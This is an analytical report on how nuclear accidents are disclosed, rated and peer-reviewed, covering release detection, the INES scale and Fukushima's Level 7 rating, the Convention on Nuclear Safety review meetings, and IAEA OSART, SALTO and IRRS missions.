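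On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed several people. The defence ministry blamed a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and said radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation on its website, then took the notice down. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died while working on an "isotope power source". Russia's weather service eventually confirmed that radiation in the city had reached 4 to 16 times its usual level. That October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

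Russia is not known to have notified the IAEA under the convention. If the device contained a reactor, Article 1 seems to cover the accident, but Russia could again deny that it had any significance abroad. Seismic and infrasound stations in the test-ban network recorded the blast. Within days, several of the network's radiation monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data.

### Do detectors matter more than the treaty?

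Many people conclude from these cases that detectors do more than any legal duty to make governments disclose releases. A government that expects its neighbours to detect the cloud within two days has little to gain from hiding it. Detectors exposed the releases of 1986 and 2017, and no treaty made either government report the release before others detected it.

But a government may face few consequences for concealing a release, even when detectors expose it. The Soviet Union's silence did damage its reputation. The G7 rebuked it, and with so few facts available a news agency passed on a claim from Kyiv that more than 2,000 people had died. Almost two years later, an unconfirmed rumour of another Soviet accident was enough to alarm Europe and draw denials from Moscow and the IAEA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*. Russia's denials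 in 2017 brought scepticism in the press but no formal penalty, probably in large part because the ruthenium did less harm abroad and no European government had to keep children away from milk. Detectors therefore put the least pressure on governments over releases that are trivial abroad but may be dangerous near the site. The convention may not cover these releases either.

Detectors also depend on the wind to carry radioactive material to them, and a government can switch off stations on its own territory. Detectors can show that material has escaped, but they can't predict later releases. Most importantly, a detector in Poland can't register a cloud that is still over Ukraine. For Polish children to get iodine on 27 April, officials in Moscow would have had to warn Poland before the cloud arrived.

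## The international scale for rating nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to give the public a single number for how serious an event is. It differs from a notification under the 1986 convention, which goes to governments and contains measurements that few members of the public could interpret.

After several accidents in the 1980s attracted press attention around the world, experts wanted a scale for them like those for earthquakes. The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency convened a group in 1989 to design one, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The group produced INES in 1990, drawing on scales that France and Japan already had. At first it covered only nuclear power plants, but it now covers civilian uses of radiation in general, including hospital equipment and transport. It excludes military accidents and sabotage,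 so it did not apply to the 2019 explosion at the Nyonoksa naval range.

### Seven levels and three criteria

Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". An event with no safety significance is Level 0. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out three criteria, and the highest result becomes the rating:

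- **People and the environment** covers radiation doses and releases, and can lead to any level up to 7.
- **Radiological barriers and controls** covers damage and contamination inside a large facility, such as a melted core, and goes no higher than Level 5.
- **Defence in depth** covers safety measures that failed without causing harm, and goes no higher than Level 3.

One of the manual's worked examples closely follows the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than 10% of the fuel melted, but the containment held, and nobody outside could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in a year. The release was far too small for even Level 4, but the accident is rated Level 5 because the core melted.

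Because the highest result sets the rating, events with the same rating can be very different. An event that leaves a plant one failure away from a serious accident is rated Level 3, and so is an accident in which a radioactive source burns a worker's hand.

For large accidents, the first criterion uses the amount of radioactive material released, not the doses people received. If officials evacuate a town quickly, doses stay low however badly the plant has failed. The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion radioactive decays per second. Some substances do far more harm per becquerel than others, so the manual converts each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose:

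$$R = \sum_i m_i A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the amount of substance $i$ released to the air and $m_i$ is its multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for iodine-131, 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239. Noble gases such as xenon have a multiplier of zero. The manual gives approximate boundaries between the levels because early estimates of a release are rough.

| Level | Name | Release (TBq of iodine-131 or equivalent) | Example |
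| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Major accident | More than 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000–50,000 | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500–5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 (for core damage) |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | No release criterion | Radiation burns to one person |
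| 2 | Incident | No release criterion | A worker's dose exceeds the annual legal limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | No release criterion | A member of the public's dose exceeds the annual legal limit |

The country where an event happens decides its rating. Almost 80 countries have appointed an INES national officer, according to the European Nuclear Society. The officers agree to report events at Level 2 and above, and any others that attract international interest, through an IAEA website, within 24 hours if possible.

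### How Fukushima reached Level 7

Japan announced the Level 7 rating on 12 April 2011, a month after the tsunami. The economy ministry (METI) statement *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gives two estimates of the release. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) derived one from an analysis of the reactors, and the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) inferred the other from radiation measurements.

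| | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Caesium × 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima, NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | 374,000 |
| Fukushima, NSC | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

The totals for Fukushima are about 7 and 13 times the Level 7 threshold, and the iodine alone would have exceeded it. They are 7% and 12% of the Chernobyl figure, which is why officials described the release as roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's. The plant's operator, TEPCO, later published a higher estimate of about 500,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 10,000 TBq each of caesium-137 and caesium-134. With a multiplier of 3 for caesium-134, that comes to 930,000 TBq.

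Although the accident was far above the threshold, its rating started lower because Japanese officials first rated separate events at Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Daini. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* counted eight such ratings, three at Level 5 and five at Level 3. By 18 March, Units 1, 2 and 3 at Daiichi each had a Level 5 rating. For the Level 7 rating, they were rated together as a single accident, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*.

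Combining the units probably mattered less than the new estimates, because even a third of NISA's total would have been more than twice the Level 7 threshold. Evidence of a melted core can justify only Level 5. A higher rating requires an estimate of the release, which Japan did not have in March.

Some outsiders had thought at the time that the Level 5 rating was too low. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* cited the expanding evacuation zone and the number of reactors involved. They were right about the rating, but the evacuation was weak evidence. The manual rules out using protective measures to set a rating, because governments may evacuate people as a precaution.

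### What the public made of it

Few people knew the scale well, and three years earlier the IAEA Bulletin (2008) had written of its "relative obscurity". Many people now heard that the accident's rating had risen two levels to match Chernobyl's. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan felt it had to explain, in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling. David Ropeik, a risk consultant, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?* that the scale was adding to the confusion of people already under stress. He argued that they wanted to know about the danger where they were that day, not how the accident compared with one decades earlier.

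This is expert opinion, not survey evidence, but nuclear officials came to a similar view. Delegates at a conference in Madrid were told that the scale had not worked as a communication tool during the accident (Dalton, 2012, *INES Did Not Play Its Part In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) set out what Japan could have said instead. On the first day, the loss of cooling justified at least Level 3, and nobody could rule out Level 7. Once it was clear that fuel had melted, "at least Level 5" would have been accurate. That wording would have left people uncertain, but everyone at the plant was uncertain too, and a later move to Level 7 would have looked less like a correction.

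The problem recurred in August 2013, when Japan's new regulator raised its rating of a radioactive water leak at the plant from Level 1 to Level 3. Kiger (2013) found it unclear what the change meant in practice. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told him it was "still the same mess".

### Self-rating and missing events

The IAEA does not check ratings independently. Olli Heinonen of Harvard's Belfer Center complained in April 2011 that there was "no vetting process". The IAEA holds that the country concerned is best placed to rate an event, which is reasonable on technical grounds, since rating a near miss requires detailed knowledge of the plant's safety systems. But the country may also want a low rating. The IAEA acknowledged a similar pressure on operators. Some used INES ratings to measure their own performance, and the more they did so, the more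 reason they had to argue for a lower rating.

Fukushima is not a clear case of deliberate underrating, because Japan's own agencies produced the figures that led to the Level 7 rating. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 shows a different weakness, which is that no country admitted to the release, so none took responsibility for rating it. The manual applies a multiplier of 6 to ruthenium-106, so a release of only about 83 TBq would reach Level 5.

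Minor events are often missing from international records. Countries have not agreed to share Level 0 and Level 1 events unless the events attract international interest, and those two levels are hard to distinguish consistently. American plants don't have to use INES, according to the NRC's *Event scale*. The NRC sends ratings to the IAEA only for events that meet the international criteria.

Even many costly accidents have no INES score. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 whose cost they could estimate, but found INES scores for only 72. About three-quarters of the Western European accidents had scores, compared with 26% of those in Asia and 20% of those in North America. Some of the accidents happened before INES existed, which may explain part of the shortfall. Still, regional comparisons based on these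 scores would partly reflect differences in reporting.

The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries. There are too few events at Level 2 and above for a meaningful comparison, and countries differ in how they report events below that level. A rating also describes a past event and doesn't estimate the chance of another.

### Scales without a maximum

On INES, a release of 50,001 TBq and one a hundred times larger are both Level 7. If the scale continued in tenfold steps above Level 7, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be Level 9, and Fukushima would be Level 7 on NISA's estimate and Level 8 on the other two.

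David Smythe, a critic of INES, proposed an alternative in 2011. His Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) works like the magnitude scale for earthquakes, with decimals and no upper limit:

$$M = \log_{10}(20R)$$

$R$ is again the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent, so an increase of 1 in $M$ means ten times the release. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, reported that four of the 33 accidents he could quantify had magnitudes between 7.3 and 8.0, while the next largest was 5.2. He suggested that an accident somewhat above magnitude 5 may run out of control, and expected a catastrophe every 12 to 15 years.

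The result of Smythe's formula depends on the release estimates. The table compares his magnitudes with those the formula gives for the official Fukushima estimates and for the releases in the INES manual's matching examples.

| Accident | Release (TBq equivalent) | Magnitude from that release | Smythe's magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl | 5.4 million | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island | Far below 10 | Below 2.3 | 7.9 |
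| Fukushima | 370,000–930,000 | 6.9–7.3 | 7.5 |
| Kyshtym | 20,500 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Estimates for Three Mile Island differ enormously. A magnitude of 7.9 implies a release about three-quarters the size of Chernobyl's. Smythe argued that American authorities and courts had suppressed evidence of the accident's severity, and cited research on cancer rates nearby. That would be a reason to question the official doses, but it does not establish a release that large. The manual's figures also put Kyshtym much closer to the smaller accidents, which reduces the group of four to two.

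This affects the statistics built on NAMS. Wheatley and colleagues used Smythe's magnitudes to test whether the largest releases were "dragon kings", extreme events that do not follow the pattern of smaller ones. A model with a separate group for these events fitted significantly better than one without it (p = 0.04). But they had only 15 accidents above their cut-off, and the extreme events were Smythe's four. Using the manual's figures for Kyshtym and Three Mile Island would leave little to test.

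Their analysis of costs does not depend on NAMS. For accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they found that the chance of a loss exceeding $x$ fell roughly as $x^{-0.55}$. A loss ten times larger was therefore only about 3.5 times rarer, and one accident could cost more than all the others combined. Fukushima accounted for almost 60% of the total cost in their database. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years. They called the uncertainty "tremendous", which is reasonable because they estimated the top end of the cost distribution from five accidents.

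They also compared costs with INES scores. Costs were about 2.7 times higher with each additional level, not ten times, and Fukushima would have needed a score of 10 or 11 to fit the trend. This shows that INES, which was never meant to measure cost, is a poor guide to it, so insurers and governments planning for accidents need another measure.

The IAEA answered critics of INES mainly by improving the advice on how to use it. Its 2014 guidance covered severe accidents that are still developing and repeated the warning against comparing plants or countries. In April 2018, experts from 51 countries reviewed a draft of a new manual with updated technical data and a chapter on communicating with the public (IAEA, 2018). This advice is a fair reply to people who misuse the ratings as statistics. It is less convincing on the Level 7 rating shared by Fukushima and Chernobyl, because the public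 did use that rating to compare the two accidents.

A magnitude scale would have rated the two accidents differently, but it would not have helped much in March 2011, when nobody had a reliable estimate of the release. It also could not rate near misses, because they release no radioactive material.

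## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its review meetings

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is meant to work before something goes wrong, whereas the notification treaty and the INES scale are used afterwards. About every three years, governments have to explain to one another how they keep their nuclear power plants safe, first in writing and then at a two-week meeting in Vienna. The tenth review meeting took place in April 2026.

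### Why governments chose an "incentive" treaty

Experts from nearly half of the IAEA's member states began drafting the treaty in 1992. In 1993, during the drafting, the GAO asked representatives of 24 countries what they wanted from it. Representatives of 21 countries opposed international enforcement and preferred general principles to binding technical standards. Twenty of those countries had nuclear plants running or under construction. The other three countries had no nuclear plants but bordered countries that did. Their representatives wanted binding standards and an international regulator, and two of them also wanted compulsory inspections.

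These positions matched the countries' interests fairly closely. Countries with reactors would have had to obey the regulator, while their neighbours would have gained protection without affecting their own power supply. But the majority also had practical arguments. An American energy official said that reactor designs varied too much for one set of detailed standards to fit them all. The United States also expected governments to agree only on a "lowest common denominator", weaker than many national rules. Officials from two of the three neighbours replied that Western countries already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the purpose of a minimum was to bring the worst plants up to it. This was a fair reply, since a minimum standard doesn't stop anyone from doing better, but it didn't answer the other objection, that the countries with the worst plants might refuse to sign.

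As a middle course, some countries that rejected binding standards were willing to use standards as a yardstick when reviewing one another. The United States opposed this too, arguing that a good review depended on the reviewers' experience. The two most senior officials in the IAEA's nuclear safety division thought the agency could verify each country's progress and set criteria for measuring it. The final treaty requires none of these measures. The IAEA serves as its secretariat, organising the meetings and circulating the documents. In the preamble to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994), the parties call it an "incentive Convention".

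One official had warned that the Convention on Nuclear Safety would be technically flawed unless it dealt with existing problem reactors. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found that Russia was still running 11 Chernobyl-type reactors in 2010, though Russian regulators said upgrades had made them safe enough. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had shut down eight old Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership. The Convention offered much smaller incentives, mainly a better reputation and advice from other regulators.

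By 2010 every country with an operating power reactor had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Iran, which has since started up its reactor at Bushehr, was still not a party in April 2026.

### What the parties promise

The Convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste stores that serve them on the same site. It leaves out military reactors, research reactors and floating plants. In 1993, 16 of the 24 countries wanted a broader treaty, most often one that included radioactive waste, but American officials expected quicker agreement if the treaty covered only power plants.

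Besides setting up an independent regulator, governments take on duties for each stage of a plant's life. They must ensure that the hazards of the site are evaluated before construction and again as necessary while the plant operates. If an accident at a proposed plant could affect neighbouring countries, the government must consult them and, if they ask, give them enough information to assess the risk themselves. Designers must use technology that experience or testing has proven. Operators must set safe limits for running the plant, report significant incidents to the regulator and learn from problems elsewhere.

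Emergency plans must cover both the site and the surrounding area, and the operator and local authorities must test them before a new plant goes beyond low power. A country without reactors also needs a plan if an accident across the border could affect it. This is one reason countries such as Austria and Luxembourg take part in the reviews.

After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland tried to add a design rule to the Convention that was stricter than the treaty's usual requirement to take "appropriate steps". The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which is not binding.

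### From national report to summary

The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) set the timetable. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties gives the dates for the latest cycle.

| Stage | Time before the meeting | Latest cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties form country groups and elect officers | About 19 months | 5 September 2024 |
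| National reports due | 7.5 months | 1 September 2025 |
| Written questions due | 4 months | 15 December 2025 |
| Answers due | 1 month | 16 March 2026 |
| Review meeting | | 13–24 April 2026 |

In its national report, each country assesses itself against the Convention, article by article, and explains what it has done about problems identified in the previous review. The regulator normally leads the work, with help from the operators. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), for example, has a section by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's safety body. A country with no plants and no plans for any can keep its report short.

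Any party can send written questions to any other through a restricted website. France received more than 240 in the latest cycle, and its regulator (ASNR) and plant operators drafted the replies, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Almost a hundred reports are too many to discuss in one room, so the parties split into country groups, each with a mix of large, small and non-nuclear countries. Until recently, the rules put the countries with the most reactors in separate groups. The parties changed the method for 2026, when there were seven groups. China and the United States were in the same group, as were France and Japan.

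The officers who run a group must come from countries outside it. Before the meeting, one of them sorts the written questions by topic and another, the rapporteur, drafts a review report on each country. At its session, each country gives a short presentation and answers questions. The group then agrees on the report's final text by consensus. The country under review is a full member of the group, so it can in principle block criticism of itself.

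The report uses four labels. Two are for praise and two for problems.

| Label | Meaning | Number in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good Practice | A proven measure that few other countries have adopted but that similar programmes could use | 22 |
| Area of Good Performance | A significant achievement for that country, even if others have done the same | 207 |
| Challenge | A difficult issue or demanding task for the country, or a weakness it needs to correct | 164 |
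| Suggestion | An action needed to meet the Convention's obligations better | 57 |

A Challenge therefore isn't necessarily a criticism. One of the two "key issues" the group identified for France was that its regulator will have to simultaneously review several applications to build reactors.

In the second week of a review meeting, rapporteurs present their groups' findings to all the parties, who then adopt a public summary by consensus. Under the 2023 guidelines, the summary identifies significant areas of concern without naming countries. The 2026 summary lists five issues that many countries share: staffing, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in safety work, emergencies during disasters and wars, and supply chains. It names the countries that failed to report or ask questions, but not those that received particular Challenges, so readers can't tell from it which plants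 have the least protection against floods.

Consensus also gives each government some control over the wording. According to ASNR, much of the discussion of the 2026 draft concerned the war in Ukraine. The published version refers to the country that had lost control of a nuclear plant in an armed conflict only as "One Contracting Party", and a footnote records that others disagreed about the Zaporizhzhia plant.

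### Canada's emergency guidance, 2014–2026

Canada publishes enough about its reviews for an outsider to follow one issue through several cycles. At the sixth review meeting, in 2014, it received a Challenge to update its guidelines for protecting the public during and after a nuclear emergency. According to the Government of Canada (2022), the health ministry addressed this by publishing guidance on criteria for emergency action, including the radiation readings at which authorities should act.

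At a later review, Canada received a follow-up Challenge to update the same document, add advice on protection strategies and get the guidance into the provinces' emergency plans. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator, wrote in its *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that the Challenge was still open in April 2026 and that Canada will have to report on it again in 2029.

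The reviewers kept the subject on Canada's agenda for 12 years, but they couldn't make Canada finish the work. Part of it is up to the provinces, which aren't accountable to the reviewers in Vienna. Canada had three other Challenges outstanding. It closed two, by approving a revised emergency plan for Ontario and by preparing its regulator to assess new types of reactor. The third, on coordinating environmental assessments between federal departments, remained open. Canada might well have revised Ontario's plan without any review, and the published record doesn't show whether it would have.

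The group also gave Canada one new Challenge, which was to finish acting on the recommendations of an independent assessment of its regulator's safety culture. CNSC staff commented that peer review under the Convention was "not always robust" and that countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. The guidelines allow this, and it has some merit because a regulator usually knows its own weaknesses better than foreign reviewers do. But a country that drafts its own Challenges can choose ones it already plans to meet, and will leave out any weakness it hasn't noticed.

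### The April 2026 meeting in figures

By April 2026 the Convention had 98 parties, made up of 97 states and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Eighty-seven attended the meeting, but eight of them gave no presentation to their group. Thirteen parties had submitted no national report, and 11 more had submitted one late.

In 2026, 33 parties asked no written questions. The other 65 asked 5,481, of which 156 received late answers and 79 received none. Canada asked 254. In 2008, the parties prepared just over 4,000 questions when 61 national reports were available, or about 65 per report. The 2026 figure was almost the same, so growing membership doesn't seem to have reduced the number of questions per report.

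Most of the gaps probably matter little for reactor safety, since none of the 13 parties that submitted no report has a nuclear power plant. Others are more worrying. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, was among the parties that reported late, which left other countries less time to study its report. Mexico, which has two reactors, asked other parties no questions. Bangladesh, which was building its first nuclear plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the questions put to them. Its silence matters because newcomers have the most to gain from the process and their neighbours have good reason to want answers.

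The parties acknowledged in the summary that a "relatively high number" of them had only partly met their obligations under the review process. The presidents of the two previous meetings had reported similar problems. A shortage of money and staff explains much of this. In the GAO's 2010 survey, half of the respondents said a lack of resources had limited their ability to attend review meetings. More than three-quarters said it kept them from sending people to every country group, since the groups meet at the same time. The United States spent about $725,000 to prepare for and attend the 2008 meeting, far more than a small regulator could afford.

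The groups also awarded the labels for good work inconsistently. The parties had introduced checklists to prevent this, but they still noted that methods and results differed between groups. Counts of these labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries.

At the time of the meeting, 12 national reports were public on the IAEA's website. Since the seventh meeting, in 2017, the IAEA has posted the remaining reports 90 days after each meeting unless the country objects. Some governments also publish their reports themselves. The NRC finished the American report in August 2025 but published it in May 2026, the month after the review, which was too late for outside engineers who found gaps in it to suggest questions to a friendly delegation.

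The parties also asked the officers of the 2026 meeting to survey the effectiveness of the Convention's processes, focusing on recent changes such as shorter sessions. The results may improve the next meeting, in April 2029, but they cannot establish whether the processes make reactors safer.

### What participants think of it

The GAO ran a more ambitious survey for its 2010 report. It sent an online questionnaire to knowledgeable officials from the 64 parties for which the Convention was then in force, and promised not to identify their answers. Officials from 32 parties responded. Those parties operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. The GAO compared the parties that answered with those that didn't by region, number of reactors, Soviet-designed reactors, EU membership and length of time in the Convention, and found no marked imbalance. It also interviewed representatives of 17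 parties, eight of which had not completed the survey.

Nearly all the respondents called the Convention very or somewhat useful for strengthening safety at home and worldwide. They most often credited the duties to maintain an independent regulator and to write a national report. More than half said the Convention had "greatly" improved communication about safety. Representatives of China and Pakistan told the GAO that the Convention had influenced their countries' decisions to make their regulators more independent.

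The GAO also asked how well peer review encouraged various qualities in the national reports.

| Quality of the report | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither effective nor ineffective | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing and acknowledging problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Describing safety measures in detail | 12 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Enough technical detail to understand specific concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

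Nobody rated the process ineffective on any of these four points. The answers were least favorable on technical detail, which a reviewer would need to find a fault in a particular plant.

Half of the respondents said that the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness. National reports describe what a government has done, but they don't have to include figures that would show whether safety had improved, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. The GAO recommended that the United States encourage other parties to include such figures. The State Department generally agreed but doubted that countries with very different programmes could settle on meaningful indicators. The GAO replied that WANO, the operators' association, already published standard ones.

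The officials' favourable answers to the GAO questionnaire are weak evidence that the Convention works. They were rating a process in which they or their colleagues took part, and many worked for regulators, whose independence and budgets the Convention supports. In part of the questionnaire, the GAO also asked for "overall impressions" of how the Convention had influenced the majority of parties, but few officials could have known much about dozens of foreign programmes. They also could not easily separate the Convention's effects from other influences. For example, the United States and 20 other countries and organisations had contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors, and the new pumps and training this money paid for would have made plants safer even without the review meetings.

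The complaint about metrics is fairly credible because it came from people who otherwise liked the Convention. Answers with specific examples are more informative than ratings. After other countries questioned its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. Contacts made at review meetings led Russia and Finland to work on better communication between their plant operators. These effects are real but modest, and neither is a measured reduction in risk.

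### Candour or public pressure

Article 27 makes countries' discussions of one another's reports confidential. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) explains that this is to allow "open and frank discussions". A regulator that admits in confidence to having too few inspectors may get useful advice, but if the admission were likely to reach the newspapers, a minister might delete it from the report first.

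Most participants accept this reasoning. About two-thirds of the officials who answered the GAO's survey said the public probably or definitely should not observe review meetings, though they are the ones who would be observed. Some told the GAO that their national reports had become more comprehensive because the process was confidential.

The argument for publicity is that a country's own parliament, press and voters have more power over its government than foreign delegates do, but need information to use it. Delegates can embarrass a government, but they can't cut its budget or vote it out. In testimony to Congress in 1999, the GAO said it was unclear how peer pressure would bring about change, and that making information public could influence whether countries complied.

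There is little evidence that publishing the national reports did any harm. For each of the first four review meetings, about half of the parties required to report posted their reports on the IAEA's public website, and three-quarters of the GAO's respondents thought the quality of reports had improved over the previous ten years. Governments may have withheld more from the reports they published, but publication did not stop the general improvement that participants saw.

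Japan posted its 2005 report on the IAEA's public website but not its report for 2008, the last review meeting before the Fukushima accident. The 2008 report would probably not have told readers that the seawalls were too low, because the officials who wrote it thought such an accident unthinkable. Readers would have been more likely to find doubts about the plant in questions from foreign engineers, but Japan had not posted its answers to those questions on the website since 2002.

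The default rule on publication has the same limitation. It covers the national reports, in which governments describe themselves, but not the country review reports, which contain the other countries' conclusions and stay on the restricted website. Governments can choose to disclose more, though one with more to hide is unlikely to do so. Canada has published its list of Challenges, and the CNSC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada* gives the questions that other countries asked Canada in the previous cycle and Canada's replies.

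In 2009 French officials suggested letting the media into the opening and closing sessions of the review meetings. The parties now let journalists attend the ceremonial parts, the opening and the adoption of the summary. In 2026 the organisers also webcast these sessions, though they reveal little about any particular country.

A better compromise would be to keep the country group discussions private but publish the written questions, the answers and the agreed Challenges. Delegates could still speak freely, and citizens could check whether their government had kept its promises. The main risk is that governments would fight harder over what counts as a Challenge. Since the group needs the agreement of the country under review, some of the more awkward findings might never be written down.

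## IAEA review missions to plants and regulators

The IAEA's OSART missions to plants and IRRS missions to regulators let foreign experts observe the work directly, but only if the country invites them. Delegates at the Convention's review meetings instead judge a country mostly from its own written report.

### An OSART mission, step by step

The IAEA started the OSART programme in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and sent the first team to the Kori nuclear plant in South Korea in August 1983. In autumn 2026 it sent another team to the same site to review Shin Kori 2, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that began commercial operation in 2012. That team's experts came from eight countries, including China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026).

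The IAEA's 2021 brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes how a mission is arranged. The government writes to the agency 18–24 months ahead. About a year before the visit, IAEA staff spend two to four days at the plant to agree on what the team will review, explain the method and plan any contact with the media. The plant, its owner or the regulator must formally commit to paying. According to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, an older page, the agency's regular budget covers the team's leader, deputy leader and secretary, and whoever requested the mission pays for the rest. Governments can also apply to use the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund.

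The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA's standards and sends the team background information at least a month before it arrives. Two IAEA staff members lead the team, which has up to 16 outside reviewers, most of whom work at nuclear plants in other countries. Up to three observers can also join from plants that expect to host a mission.

A standard mission covers ten areas:

- leadership and management
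- training
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support
- learning from past events
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness
- accident management

The team is on site for up to three weeks. Reviewers read procedures and interview staff, but generally spend more than half of the review period in the plant, watching people work. For each review area, a member of the plant's staff checks that the reviewer has understood what they saw. The team meets daily to compare notes and group similar facts. For example, if one reviewer sees a worker without a helmet and another sees an unguarded machine, the team may combine the two into a single finding about industrial safety.

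Findings come under three labels. A recommendation means the plant needs to come closer to an IAEA standard. A suggestion is a way to improve an existing programme. A good practice is something outstanding that other plants could copy. The team settles the findings by consensus and discusses them with the plant's staff. A senior plant employee attends the team's meetings throughout the review.

At Shin Kori 2, the team recommended better industrial safety arrangements and better control of radioactive contamination. Prokerala's *IAEA recommends safety improvements at S. Korean nuclear reactor in Busan* (2026) reports a third recommendation, missing from World Nuclear News' account, to improve how staff carry out and control operations, including how accurately they pass on operating information. This is probably the most important of the three for reactor safety, because a shift that misunderstands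 the state of the plant can make a small fault worse. The good practices were a virtual system in which control room and field operators train together, a mechanical process for handling filter waste, and a system that warns the plant of external hazards.

The final report is due within three months of the visit. At first only the IAEA, the plant's owner and the regulator receive it. It becomes public after 90 days unless the host country objects, so the Shin Kori 2 report could appear around May 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on press releases, which tend to be flattering. The IAEA also credited the operators of Novovoronezh in Russia (IAEA, 2025) and Rooppur in Bangladesh (IAEA, 2025) with a commitment to improving safety, so that phrase doesn't distinguish good plants from bad ones.

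About 18 months after the main visit, three to five people normally return for a week to check what the plant has done about each recommendation and suggestion. For Shin Kori 2, that would be around May 2028.

### Design and ageing

OSART missions review how a plant is run, not how it was designed. The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* describes careful design as a prerequisite for a safe plant and leaves design reviews to other missions. The team at Shin Kori 2 could therefore praise a system that warns of external hazards, but it was not there to judge whether the plant's walls and pumps would survive them. A plant can't pass or fail an OSART mission. The IAEA states that these missions are not regulatory inspections and do not try to evaluate a plant's overall safety.

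The IAEA reviews how plants manage ageing through missions called Safety Aspects of Long-Term Operation (SALTO). Metal, cables and concrete deteriorate over decades, so an owner that wants to run a reactor beyond its planned life has to show that they will last. The IAEA considers the last ten years of the planned life the best time for such a review. Mihama 3 in Japan, which started up in 1976 with a nominal life of 40 years, hosted a SALTO mission in April 2024, eight years after that period ended.

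A team of four returned to Mihama for four days in November 2026. They found that the plant had finished its long-term operation programme and introduced adequate checks that equipment could withstand harsh conditions. The plant still had to improve its oversight of work on ageing, its use of experience from other organisations and its handling of data, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (2026).

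A similar return visit to Oskarshamn 3 in Sweden that October found that the plant had not yet properly identified and rechecked all of its "time-limited" analyses, which estimate how components age over a set period. An analysis that covers 40 years of wear doesn't show whether a component will still be sound after 60. The reactor dates from 1985, and its owners are considering running it for 80 years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA carries out fresh LTO review mission to Oskarshamn* (2026).

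### Reviewing the regulator

The IAEA launched the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 by merging several older services, and France hosted the first full mission that year. The regulator under review first answers a long questionnaire and assesses itself against the IAEA's requirements for regulators. A small group may visit early to identify the main issues. Then a team of senior regulators from other countries, with a few IAEA staff, spends one or two weeks reading documents, interviewing officials and usually watching an inspection.

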